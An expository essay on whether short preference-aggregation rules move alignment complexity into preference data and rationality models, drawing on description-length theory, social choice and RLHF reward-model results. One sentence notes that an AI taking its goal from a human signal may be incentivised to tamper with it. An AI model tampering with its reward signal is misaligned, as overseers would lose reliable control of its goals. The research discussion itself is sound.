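# Simple aggregation rules and learned preferences: where the complexity of the specification goes

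## What does it mean to apply a simple rule to learned preferences?

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. It is hard to specify what a system should aim for by writing a list of goals, because people want many different things and cannot state most of them exactly. Some proposals therefore replace the list with a short instruction: observe people, infer what each of them wants, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

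*The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a system that serves a single user. The system observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to make the world better according to those preferences. With several users, it also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or score. The simplest such rule is addition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises four assumptions behind the dominant practice of alignment, including preference aggregation. The paper identifies a related assumption, that a numerical function represents a person's preferences well, in inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of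 tuning chatbots on people's judgements.

### One dinner for three people

Suppose a system is ordering a shared dinner for Amina, Boris and Clara and has to choose between curry and pizza. It has a year of each person's orders and messages about food. These records are the preference data, meaning the choices, comparisons, statements or other behaviour from which a system learns preferences.

Amina and Boris are easy to read. Clara is harder. She has ordered pizza nearly every week, but pizza also stands at the top of the menu in her app, and in one message she complained that she was sick of it. Perhaps she likes pizza and was in a bad mood that day. Perhaps she meant the complaint and orders pizza out of habit. To choose between these readings the system needs a rationality model, which is whatever a designer assumes, or a system learns, about how a person gets from wants to actions, mistakes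 included. With some invented scores out of ten, the two readings come out like this:

| | Curry | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 8 | 3 |
| Boris | 6 | 5 |
| Clara, if her orders show her taste | 2 | 9 |
| Clara, if her orders show habit | 6 | 5 |

Pizza wins by 17 to 16 on the first reading of Clara, and curry wins by 20 to 13 on the second. The records and the addition rule were the same both times, so the different winner is due only to the rationality model.

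The rule, the preference data and the rationality model together make up the total specification, which is everything needed to determine which outcomes the system ranks higher. Designers write only part of this (the written specification) and leave the system to observe the rest. "Add up what people want" is very short, but the total specification may still be long.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A policy is a complete description of what the agent does in every situation. Christiano pictures it as a vast lookup table with an entry for every sequence of observations a person could make. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each situation and action a score. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it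 contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A decomposition of a policy π is any pair of a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

Clara's ordering has at least two decompositions. One pairs a reward function that favours pizza with a planner that picks the favourite. The other pairs a reward function that favours curry with a planner that picks whatever is at the top of the menu. The rationality model is a view about her planner. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of what a person does leads only to mimicry, which here means ordering another pizza. To serve Clara better than she serves herself, the system needs a rationality model to identify which parts of her behaviour are errors.

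Designers commonly fill the gap by assuming noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as the most common model of choice in machine learning and alignment. Applied to a year of Clara's orders, it would imply that she likes pizza.

### How to measure the length of a specification

To tell whether a short rule shortens the whole specification, we need a way to measure length. In algorithmic information theory, an object's description length, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program in a given language that outputs the object.

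Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop can print it, and besides the fixed text of the loop, the program must contain only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. For a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that quotes the record in full, so its description length is about 10,000 bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The digits of π also look random, but a short program can generate them indefinitely.

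Conditional description length is the length of the shortest program that outputs one object when given another as input, not counting the length of the input. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, write it C(x|y), the complexity of x given y. If the machine already has the record of 10,000 coin tosses, it can print them in reverse order with the instruction "Print the input backwards", which stays the same length however long the record is. The reversed record on its own still has a description length of about 10,000 bits. Similarly, a program that learns preferences and adds them up may be short once the machine has the preference data, but the resulting ranking, on its own, may take as many bits to describe as the data and the program together.

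Both measures depend on the programming language, but only to a limited extent, which Grünwald and Vitányi explain with a compiler. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of any Java program turns it into a LISP program, so the shortest LISP description of any string exceeds the shortest Java description by at most the length of the compiler. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant has no upper bound over all possible pairs of languages, and that someone could design a language in which a favourite object has the one-character description "0". In a passage that Bauwens and colleagues quote, Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. That was a judgement about which languages are reasonable, not a theorem. If he was right, a gap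 of a million bits between two specifications is meaningful, but a gap of fifty bits is not.

No program can compute the description length of every string. Ordinary compression software gives an upper bound, which is decent for many strings, but nobody can directly measure how many bits it takes to describe human values. Arguments in this area therefore have to rely on inequalities, or on building one description from another and counting the bits this adds.

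The same measure can be used to choose between explanations. A simplicity prior gives shorter explanations higher probability before anyone considers the evidence. In the version that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, each extra bit roughly halves the probability, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. "Clara likes pizza" would start out much more likely than "Clara likes pizza except on the second Tuesday of the month", even if both fit every order she has placed.

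### The complexity of value thesis and its exemption

The best-known argument that human values are long in this sense is the complexity of value thesis, and its standard statement is the Arbital article *Complexity of value*. According to the thesis, if an AI has to do the right things "without further looking at humans" after it is built, its preferences must contain a large amount of data, and a small amount of code would not be enough to make it act acceptably. The article's shortest version is "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences".

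Arbital breaks the thesis into three propositions. The first is that what people value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. As support, the article cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It also describes a hypothetical exchange in which someone explains worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that the earlier ones did not imply.

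The second proposition is that attempts to compress all this into one elegant principle fail, as Bentham's attempt to reduce value to pleasure did. The third is that value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of value might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. For instance, the missing bytes might have contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result.

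Arbital argues for the second proposition by counting. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes will compress to 990 bytes. The actual fraction is far smaller, since ten bytes are eighty bits and each bit roughly halves it. But the count applies to strings drawn at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values, and a non-random process can have a short description even when its output is long and looks patternless, as the digits of π do. Arbital concedes that no central demonstration rules out every simple proposal, and that one cannot definitely establish the thesis without first settling some questions of metaethics. The variety of Frankena's list and the record of failed reductions still support a strong presumption in its favor.

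Description length ignores running time, so a tiny program that kept re-running evolution until it produced something like humanity might count as a short description of human values. The Arbital article's formal truth condition excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard enormous numbers of thinking beings. The thesis therefore covers only specifications that someone could acceptably use, which makes it a little weaker than its wording in terms of Kolmogorov complexity suggests.

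For simple rules, however, the important term is "non-meta". A reply in the discussion below the article explains that meta solutions add a level of indirection, whereas a non-meta solution would write the one true goal directly into code. The reply's examples of meta solutions include a system that learns human values from labelled data and asks about ambiguities it detects, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

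"Add up what people want" is a meta solution in this sense. It does not mention friendship, freedom or curry. The same program would rank outcomes differently for a population with different tastes, because everything particular about the goal comes from the data. So the thesis doesn't seem to apply to this rule at all, since the designers write only one line even if values are as complex as Arbital supposes.

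In the Arbital article *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes the complexity of human values from the complexity of the smallest program that would get an advanced AI to learn them. He argues that the complexity of the values must in some sense be inside human brains, since people cannot even talk about anything their brains do not point to. The program could be small, given the right complex inputs. But he says nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory rule of this kind, even in outline. He thinks finding one is hard partly because people make mistakes, particularly about complicated questions, and partly because an AI that takes its goal from a human signal may have an incentive to tamper with the signal.

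An earlier paper gives some idea of how short such a rule can look on the page, and of what it leaves out. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to state preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, for a world that contains only physical stuff and no ready-made list of agents. He worked with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. Stripped of its time indices, his measure of how good a whole history h is comes to

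total(h) = Σ over structures s, Σ over utility functions u, of P(u | s) · u(h)

A utility function here is like a reward function, except that it scores whole histories. The formula sums over every structure s in the world and every possible utility function u, weighting each u by the probability that s has it. By Bayes' theorem, this probability, P(u | s), is proportional to P(s | u) · P(u).

These two lines contain all three parts of the proposal. The sums are the aggregation rule, and the structures found in the world are the preference data. The rationality model is P(s | u), the probability that an approximately rational agent aiming at u would have chosen the structure s. For P(u), Oesterheld suggests a simplicity prior. He outlines both distributions without fully specifying them, and remarks that P(s | u) seems to require a solution to the problem of what rational choice is. The formula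 is short partly because it includes the rationality model only as a term to be specified later. Oesterheld also sets aside the question of how to compare one person's utility with another's.

Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the idea of learning a utility function from human behaviour that is good enough for an AI to improve on what people would do for themselves. A commenter on the essay imagined a defender of this idea arguing that a pointer to all the data of the past avoids the argument from complexity, because it packs a great deal of information into a simple instruction. The commenter replied, "But the instruction is not simple!" Somebody has to specify which part of the world is the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how to infer goals from actions or brains. In the commenter's view, observation alone supplies none of this.

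The claim to test is that a short aggregation rule moves the complexity of the specification into the preference data and the rationality model instead of removing it. This could be true of one and not the other. Moving complexity into the data could help designers, because the data already exist and nobody has to write them. It is less clear that designers can get the rationality model from observation. Clara's two decompositions fit the same orders, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that neither complete knowledge of behaviour nor a preference for simplicity is enough to identify the right one. If designers have to write whatever else is needed to identify it, the short rule saves them less work the more they have to write.

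## Why does a short rule not make the whole specification short?

A rule such as "add up what people want" contains no facts about what anyone wants, so the rest of the specification must supply them. A calculation with description lengths gives a lower bound on how many bits must come from outside the rule.

### The length inequality

The system computes its final ranking of outcomes, u, by running the aggregation rule f on the preference data D and the rationality model M. K(x) is the description length of x.

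To get a limit on K(u), build a program that prints u. Take the shortest programs for D, M and f and put them one after another. In front, add a few lines that make the machine run the first two and pass their output to the third. A shorter program for u may exist, but the shortest one cannot be longer than this, so

K(u) ≤ K(f) + K(D) + K(M) + c

The constant c is the length of the added lines, which stay the same however large the data set is. (The machine has to see where each program ends, so K here is the "prefix" version of description length, in which every program marks its own end.)

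*Complexity and Avoidance* (2022) states the standard theorem behind this: for a computable function with any number of inputs, the description length of the output is at most the sum of the inputs' description lengths, plus a constant. That constant includes the function's own description length. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the function's length as a separate term in the single-input version, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), which he calls "information non-increase" in *Algorithmic Information Theory: a brief non-technical guide to the field* (2007).

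Moving the terms around gives the minimum that the data and the rationality model must hold between them:

K(D) + K(M) ≥ K(u) − K(f) − c

If the final ranking takes a million bits to specify and the rule takes 400, D and M must supply about 999,600. Halving the length of the rule would mean D and M had to supply another 200.

A short rule applied to a small amount of data can produce a long ranking, but that ranking still has a short description, because the rule and the data together describe it. In the same way, a short program that prints a million digits of π is a short description of those digits. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a related result about the information that one object contains about another. A deterministic procedure can increase that information by no more than a constant, and a randomised procedure can increase it by much more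 only with negligible probability. If Clara's records contain no information about whether she orders pizza out of habit, further analysis of them will not reveal it. A programmer who knows the answer could write it into the program, but it would then count towards the length of f or M.

The inequality is a theorem, but the conclusion that D and M must hold a great deal also needs the premise that u is complex, which nobody can prove for a particular ranking. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, set out a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any list of true axioms there is a limit N, and the axioms cannot prove that any specific string has a description length greater than N. The limit is at most the description length of the axioms plus a constant. The usual axioms of mathematics are short, so in any reasonable language they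 cannot prove that a particular ranking takes a billion bits, even if it does. The case for a complex u therefore has to rest on evidence such as Frankena's list and the record of failed reductions.

### A thousand people and ten dishes

Suppose a thousand people each rank ten dishes, and a system combines their lists into one ranking for a shared dinner. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order ten dishes. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that specifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, and that the bits for independent choices add up. One ranking therefore takes log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, and a thousand independent rankings take about 21,800.

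For the rule, take the Borda count, which adds up each dish's positions in the lists and puts the dish with the lowest total first. One line of Python is enough:

`sorted(range(10),key=lambda o:sum(r.index(o)for r in D))`

The rule is 56 characters long, or 392 bits at seven bits per character. The rationality model is almost empty, because the system takes every list at face value. The whole specification is about 22,200 bits, so the rule makes up less than two per cent of it.

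The group's final ranking, however, is a single ordering of ten dishes. We can specify it by its position in a numbered list of all 3,628,800 orderings, which takes at most about 22 bits plus a small constant. Specifying it through the rule and the members' preferences takes about a thousand times as many bits.

The extra length lets us specify the group's ranking without knowing it in advance. Somebody who already knew the ranking could write down its number and skip the survey, but nobody knows it. The rule also works unchanged for a different thousand people. It discards most of the information in the survey because it needs only ten totals, each between 0 and 9,000, which would fit into about 131 bits. But nobody can work out the totals without collecting the lists.

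In this example the inequality holds by a wide margin, so it doesn't force the data to be long. It does if the system serves each person a separate dish. An outcome is then a list of a thousand dishes, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and the system ranks them by adding up each person's score for their own dish. This ranking contains everyone's tastes. We can recover Amina's by holding the other 999 dishes fixed and checking how the system orders the ten outcomes that differ only in her dish. A few extra lines therefore turn any program for u into a program for the whole survey, so u cannot be much simpler than D. For nearly every set of unrelated rankings, K(u) is about 21,800 bits, so if the rule takes about 400 bits, the data must supply about 21,400.

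Decisions about a society's future are probably more like the separate dishes than the shared dinner, because much of what makes an outcome good differs from person to person. This is a reason to expect u to be complex, but the arithmetic cannot prove that it is.

Real people's tastes are related, so their preferences can be compressed. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the identity K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x), which holds up to a logarithmic term. It means that a description of two lists needs only the first list and whatever is new in the second. Suppose everyone starts from one common order and either keeps it or swaps a single pair of neighbouring dishes. Each person then has ten possible lists, so recording their choice takes 3.3 bits, and the survey shrinks from 21,800 bits to about 3,300. With separate dishes, the final ranking shrinks by the same amount because it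 contains nothing beyond the survey and the rule, and the survey still supplies nearly all of its information.

### When the data are free

Designers don't write the survey. They collect it, so the length that matters to them is the conditional one. Supplying D free and repeating the construction gives

K(u | D) ≤ K(f) + K(M | D) + c

and the data term is gone. In the example with separate dishes, the total specification still takes about 22,200 bits, but the written specification is about 400. The people who answered the survey supplied the other 98 per cent. This is a real saving and the best thing about learning preferences, even though the total is as long as before.

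The remaining term is K(M | D), the part of the rationality model that the data do not supply. It was close to zero in the survey only because the system took the lists at face value. Clara's orders, however, could reflect either taste or habit. If the records leave one such question open for each of a thousand people, and the answers are independent, M needs a thousand bits beyond D, which is already two and a half times the length of the rule. With ten open questions per person, it needs 10,000. If a system can work out the answers from the data, K(M | D) is small. A later section discusses whether it can.

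Moving the terms around as before gives

K(M | D) ≥ K(u | D) − K(f) − c

In arguments about simple rules, it is easy to confuse K(u) with K(u | D). The complexity of value thesis supports the claim that K(u) is large. But a ranking can need a very long description on its own and a very short one once the data are available, as in the example of the separate dishes. An argument that a short rule leaves designers with a lot to write must therefore show that K(u | D) is large, and Frankena's list is not evidence of that.

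Leaving the data out of the specification's length also ignores the work of defining that data. A survey table already marks who ranked what. The physical world contains no such table, so somebody has to specify how to get from atoms to people and their choices.

### Oesterheld's formula, term by term

Oesterheld tried to write a specification that does this for his world of cells, where a structure is any finite selection of cells with their current values. Earlier formal versions of utilitarianism, such as the economist John Harsanyi's, took the agents and their utility functions as given, but Oesterheld wanted to derive both from the physics.

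Oesterheld's full formula also sums over time steps, so a structure counts again at every moment it exists. The difficult part is P(g | s), the probability that a lump of matter s has the goal g (a utility function, renamed here because u now stands for the final ranking). He remarks that "true intentions" do not really exist in a purely physical world. To give the probability a meaning, he imagines that somebody chose the structure to maximise g, and asks how likely they would have been to choose s. That likelihood is P(s | g), and Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior P(g) to give P(g | s).

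A structure that is good at raising g gets a higher P(s | g). If many other structures would do equally well, each gets a smaller share, because the probabilities over all structures at a given place and time add up to one. In Oesterheld's example, entropy rises around an organism, but it also rises nearly everywhere else, so the rise is poor evidence that the organism wants it. The prior P(g) reduces the weight of contrived goals that suit the structure perfectly, such as the goal of being exactly this arrangement of cells.

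In terms of the inequality, P(s | g) and P(g) both belong to M, so nearly everything difficult about the formula is in M.

P(s | g) describes an approximately rational chooser, so the designer has to specify how much and in which ways the chooser departs from rationality. For Clara, the designer must decide how likely a person who prefers curry is to order pizza every week because it is at the top of the menu. A designer who sets that probability very low will conclude that she likes pizza.

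The simplicity prior that Oesterheld suggests for P(g) takes only a couple of lines to define, and he does not require it to rule out "evil" or "banal" goals. But the length inequality applies only to rules that a machine can run, and no machine can compute this prior. A short definition may have no program at all, as is the case with description length itself. Oesterheld acknowledges that his formula is incomputable, so anyone who wanted to use it would have to write an approximation, and the inequality would apply to the length of that approximation.

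Oesterheld avoids having to define life, consciousness or personhood by counting every structure as an agent. He relies on the probabilities to assign stones and patches of empty space a constant utility function, which scores all histories alike and so affects no decision. The probabilities would have to be right for a huge number of structures. A toy world of only 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cells, about 10³⁰, and each is a structure at every time step. If the probabilities gave each stray structure even a tiny preference, and these did not cancel out, they would outweigh the preferences of the few structures that anybody cares about. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and that incomputability makes this hard to check.

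The pseudonymous essayist niplav (2023) raises the same difficulty against preference utilitarianism in general, and splits it into an identification problem (which physical structures have preferences) and a location problem (where in them the preferences are). If behaviour alone determines preferences, every physical system has them, and any system in equilibrium has apparently satisfied them. Even if we consider only humans, niplav argues, an observer who assumes no irrationality can read each person as perfectly fulfilling their own preferences at every moment. The formula does not distinguish real agents from stones, or Clara's habits from her tastes, unless somebody builds those distinctions into M.

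### Could a short program generate humanity?

Oesterheld points out that applying his formula to the real world would require full information about it at the level of particles. The preference data would then amount to a complete history of the universe. The strongest objection to the accounting so far is that even this history might have a short description. People are a product of evolution, and evolution is a product of physics. If the laws of physics are short, a short program could simulate the universe through the evolution of humanity and print everything that people say and do. K(D) would then be small. If M were also short, K(u) would be small too, and the premise of a complex final ranking would be false.

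Arbital considers a version in which a Turing machine with 100 states re-runs evolution many times and picks out a species similar to humanity. A two-symbol machine of that size has an instruction table with 200 entries of about 8.7 bits each, or roughly 1,700 bits in total. That is less than a tenth of the size of the dinner survey.

One answer is that the short program would generate the wrong data. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that a program that computes every possible universe can be much shorter than one that computes only ours. The short program can take turns running all programs, a few steps at a time, until it eventually reaches every computable universe. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports a similar point by the physicist Max Tegmark, that a trivial program lists all the integers,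 while a typical large integer takes many bits to write down. Likewise, a few equations in general relativity specify a whole family of solutions, but a typical single solution needs vast amounts of initial data.

D may need a long description for the same reason the dinner survey does. A few lines of code can print every possible survey of a thousand people, but identifying the real one takes another 21,800 bits. If chance events shaped human history, most of its description length may likewise go to identifying which possible history happened. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* assumes that the rules behind any long record of a noisy world compress well, but that the complexity of the record grows in proportion to its length. The same work leaves open whether truly random processes exist. If they do not, and the universe also began in a simple state, even the apparent noise has a short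 description. The program would still have to specify where to find humanity, but picking out one place among 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 332 bits.

Arbital's version needs only a species whose values are close enough to ours, not our own history. In that version, the machine creates and discards a hundred billion intelligent species to find one. If one of them were acceptable, a program could identify it by its number, which would take only 37 bits. Nobody could learn that number without running the simulation, but description length does not count the difficulty of finding a program. The objection that the simulation yields the wrong data is therefore weaker than it first looks.

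Arbital replies that such a program would need too much computing power and would harm the beings inside it. Neither objection is about the program's length, so Arbital in effect concedes that if such a machine exists, human values have a short description in Kolmogorov's sense.

Changing the measure of length doesn't restore the point. Hutter describes a variant, due to the mathematician Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Even a run of 10¹⁰⁰ steps would add only 332 bits. Ruling out the simulation requires either a hard limit on computation or the moral objection.

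Even if the objection is completely right and K(D) is only a couple of thousand bits, the conditional inequality does not change, because it already takes D as given. The simulation's output would describe Clara, her menu, all her orders and the state of every neuron in her brain, but it would not mark any of those orders as mistakes. Anyone who wanted to make better choices for her than she makes herself would still need a rationality model, and would have to write whatever part of it they could not compute from the output.

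## Is the aggregation rule itself as short as it looks?

The aggregation rule for the dinner survey was one line of Python that computed the Borda count, but "add up what people want" describes many other rules equally well. Before a machine can run that instruction, somebody has to decide whose preferences to include, how to put different people's preferences on the same scale, which options to compare, and whether to add scores, multiply them or count votes. Any of these decisions can change the winner.

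### Fifty-one against forty-nine

Suppose 51 per cent of a population rank A over B over C, and the other 49 per cent rank B over C over A. Majority comparison takes the options two at a time. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so A wins.

The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. A averages 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 points per person, B averages 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49, and C averages 0.49. B wins, since nobody ranks it last.

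Adding utilities can make either A or B the winner. Suppose each person's scores run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. A's average is then 0.51. B's average is 0.49 plus 0.51 times the majority's score for B, so B wins if the majority scores it above about 0.04, and A wins if the score is lower. The rankings don't include that score, because someone who ranks A over B over C might like B nearly as much as A or hardly more than C.

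The range from 0 to 1 was also a choice. If the majority cares far more about the question, its scores might be 10 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, while the minority's might be 0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. A then averages 5.1 and B only 2.49. The majority still values B at a fifth of A, which would be enough for B to win on the 0-to-1 scale.

### One person's scale against another's

A respectable argument for adding up people's utilities comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then a weighted sum of the members' utilities must represent its preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this theorem.

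The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and weights are interchangeable with scales because doubling Amina's weight has the same effect as doubling all her scores. One option is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, but this gives someone who hardly cares about dinner as much influence as someone with a food allergy.

Multiplying the scores removes the need for a common unit. If all of Amina's scores go up tenfold, every option's product goes up tenfold, so the order stays the same. Economists call the product of utilities Nash welfare, and it favours more equal outcomes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but for two people the first response has a product of 4 and the second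 has a product of 3.

The product needs a meaningful zero instead. Adding 5 to all of one person's scores leaves the sum's ranking of the options unchanged, but it may change the product's ranking. If each person's last choice scores 0, the minority's scores reduce A's product to 0 and the majority's scores reduce C's to 0, so B wins however little the majority likes it.

### Who counts, and what they choose between

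Under majority comparison, a shift of two percentage points in the population would make B the winner instead of A. So it matters whether the count includes children, foreigners or people not yet born. In practice, the people counted are often whoever happened to supply the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss to the students who need the money.

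The list of options matters just as much. Here are the average Borda points per person in the original example and after three changes to it:

| | A | B | C | Near-copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rankings | 1.02 | **1.49** | 0.49 | |
| C removed | **0.51** | 0.49 | | |
| Near-copy of A added | **2.02** | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Majority falsely reports A over C over B | **1.02** | 0.98 | 1.00 | |

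Removing C makes A the winner, even though nobody ranks C first and everybody ranks it below B. Adding a near-copy of A that everybody ranks just below the original has the same effect. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies a particular problem for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. They describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. But the fix requires somebody to specify how to measure the similarity between two responses.

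In the last row, the majority gets its favourite by pretending to dislike B, which shows how the Borda count rewards lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Here it would choose A with 51 per cent probability and B with 49 per cent.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem is unavoidable for rules that use only rankings. If a rule turns any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders A and B based only on how people order A and B, then it must always copy one particular person's ranking. The Borda count fails the condition about A and B, as the removal of C shows. Majority comparison meets it but does not always produce a ranking,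 because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow's theorem does not apply to adding utilities, which uses information that rankings lack, provided that people's scores are comparable. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), Qiu (2025) proved similar impossibility results for AI alignment from a finite sample of preferences.

### How reward models came to use the Borda count

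Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with people choosing the better of two responses. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response r a score, and tune the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The fitting step assumes a form of noisy rationality known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which a beats b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

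The same fitted scores apply to everyone, but people's answers also depend on things the training data leave out, such as who is answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these things hidden context. They prove that when hidden context affects the comparisons, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which here means the average probability that an option beats another.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. Options with higher scores also have higher predicted average win rates. So ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate.

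In the example, A wins 51 per cent of its comparisons on average, B 74.5 per cent and C 24.5 per cent. These figures are the earlier Borda points divided by two. The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for each option. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

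Routine data cleaning can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first reduce the judgments on each pair of responses to a single majority verdict, treating disagreement as noise. Fitting a reward model to these verdicts gives the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the cleaning changes the winner from B to A.

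Real reward models also depart from the theorem, because they compute every score from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues about models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. For a wide class of fitting methods, the fitted model sometimes ranks one response above another even though everybody prefers the second, which the Borda count never does.

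Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks options in the same order as the intended sum of utilities if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every option (plus a mild technical condition). The Pell Grant example violates this assumption because one option matters a great deal to a minority. With invented numbers, if 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 units, but the information loses 80 per cent of its comparisons.

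The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking. This is one way to compare preferences across people, but it tends to give extreme preferences little weight. That harms the low-income students, though Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

They also tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models' training data did not include which standard applied. They measured how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards) above a safe one. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7 per cent of the time, one trained on the helpfulness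 half 52.4 per cent, and one trained on both 25.1 per cent. So the aggregation problem arises even without disagreement between people, whenever a dataset mixes two standards without labelling them. The result is what one would expect from averaging win rates over both halves, but the experiment does not isolate the Borda count as the cause.

### How much welfare can a rule based on comparisons lose?

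Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

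They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). The number β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 more about 99 per cent of the time, and an option worth 0.1 more about 62 per cent of the time. If each person answers a single comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

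(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and for large β it is close to β/2.

The proof constructs a population in which pairwise comparisons don't reveal the best option. At β = 5, about 20 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for option a and 0 for everything else. The other 80 per cent have a utility of 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. The minority nearly always chooses a and the majority leans only slightly against it, so the two effects cancel and every pair of options splits fifty-fifty. Option a has about two and a half times the average utility of any other option, but a rule that uses only the comparisons can do no better than guess which option it is.

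Noise in people's choices helps because it reveals something about how strongly they prefer an option, since people waver more when they care less. Without noise, a slight preference would look exactly like a strong one, and distortion would have to grow with the number of options. But only the product of β and the utility difference affects a choice, and Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β. Someone who chooses twice as consistently as her neighbour therefore appears to care twice as much. Assuming the same β puts everyone's preferences on a common scale, but it doesn't show that the scale is right.

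Under these assumptions, the Borda count, and so the idealised reward model, has a distortion of at most the square of the bound above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average in direct comparison. This guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example with 51 and 49 per cent, Nash learning would put all the weight on A if people always followed their rankings, since A beats both of its rivals. But if the majority scores B at 0.5, the averages are 0.51 for A and 0.745 for B, so B, the Borda winner, is the better choice.

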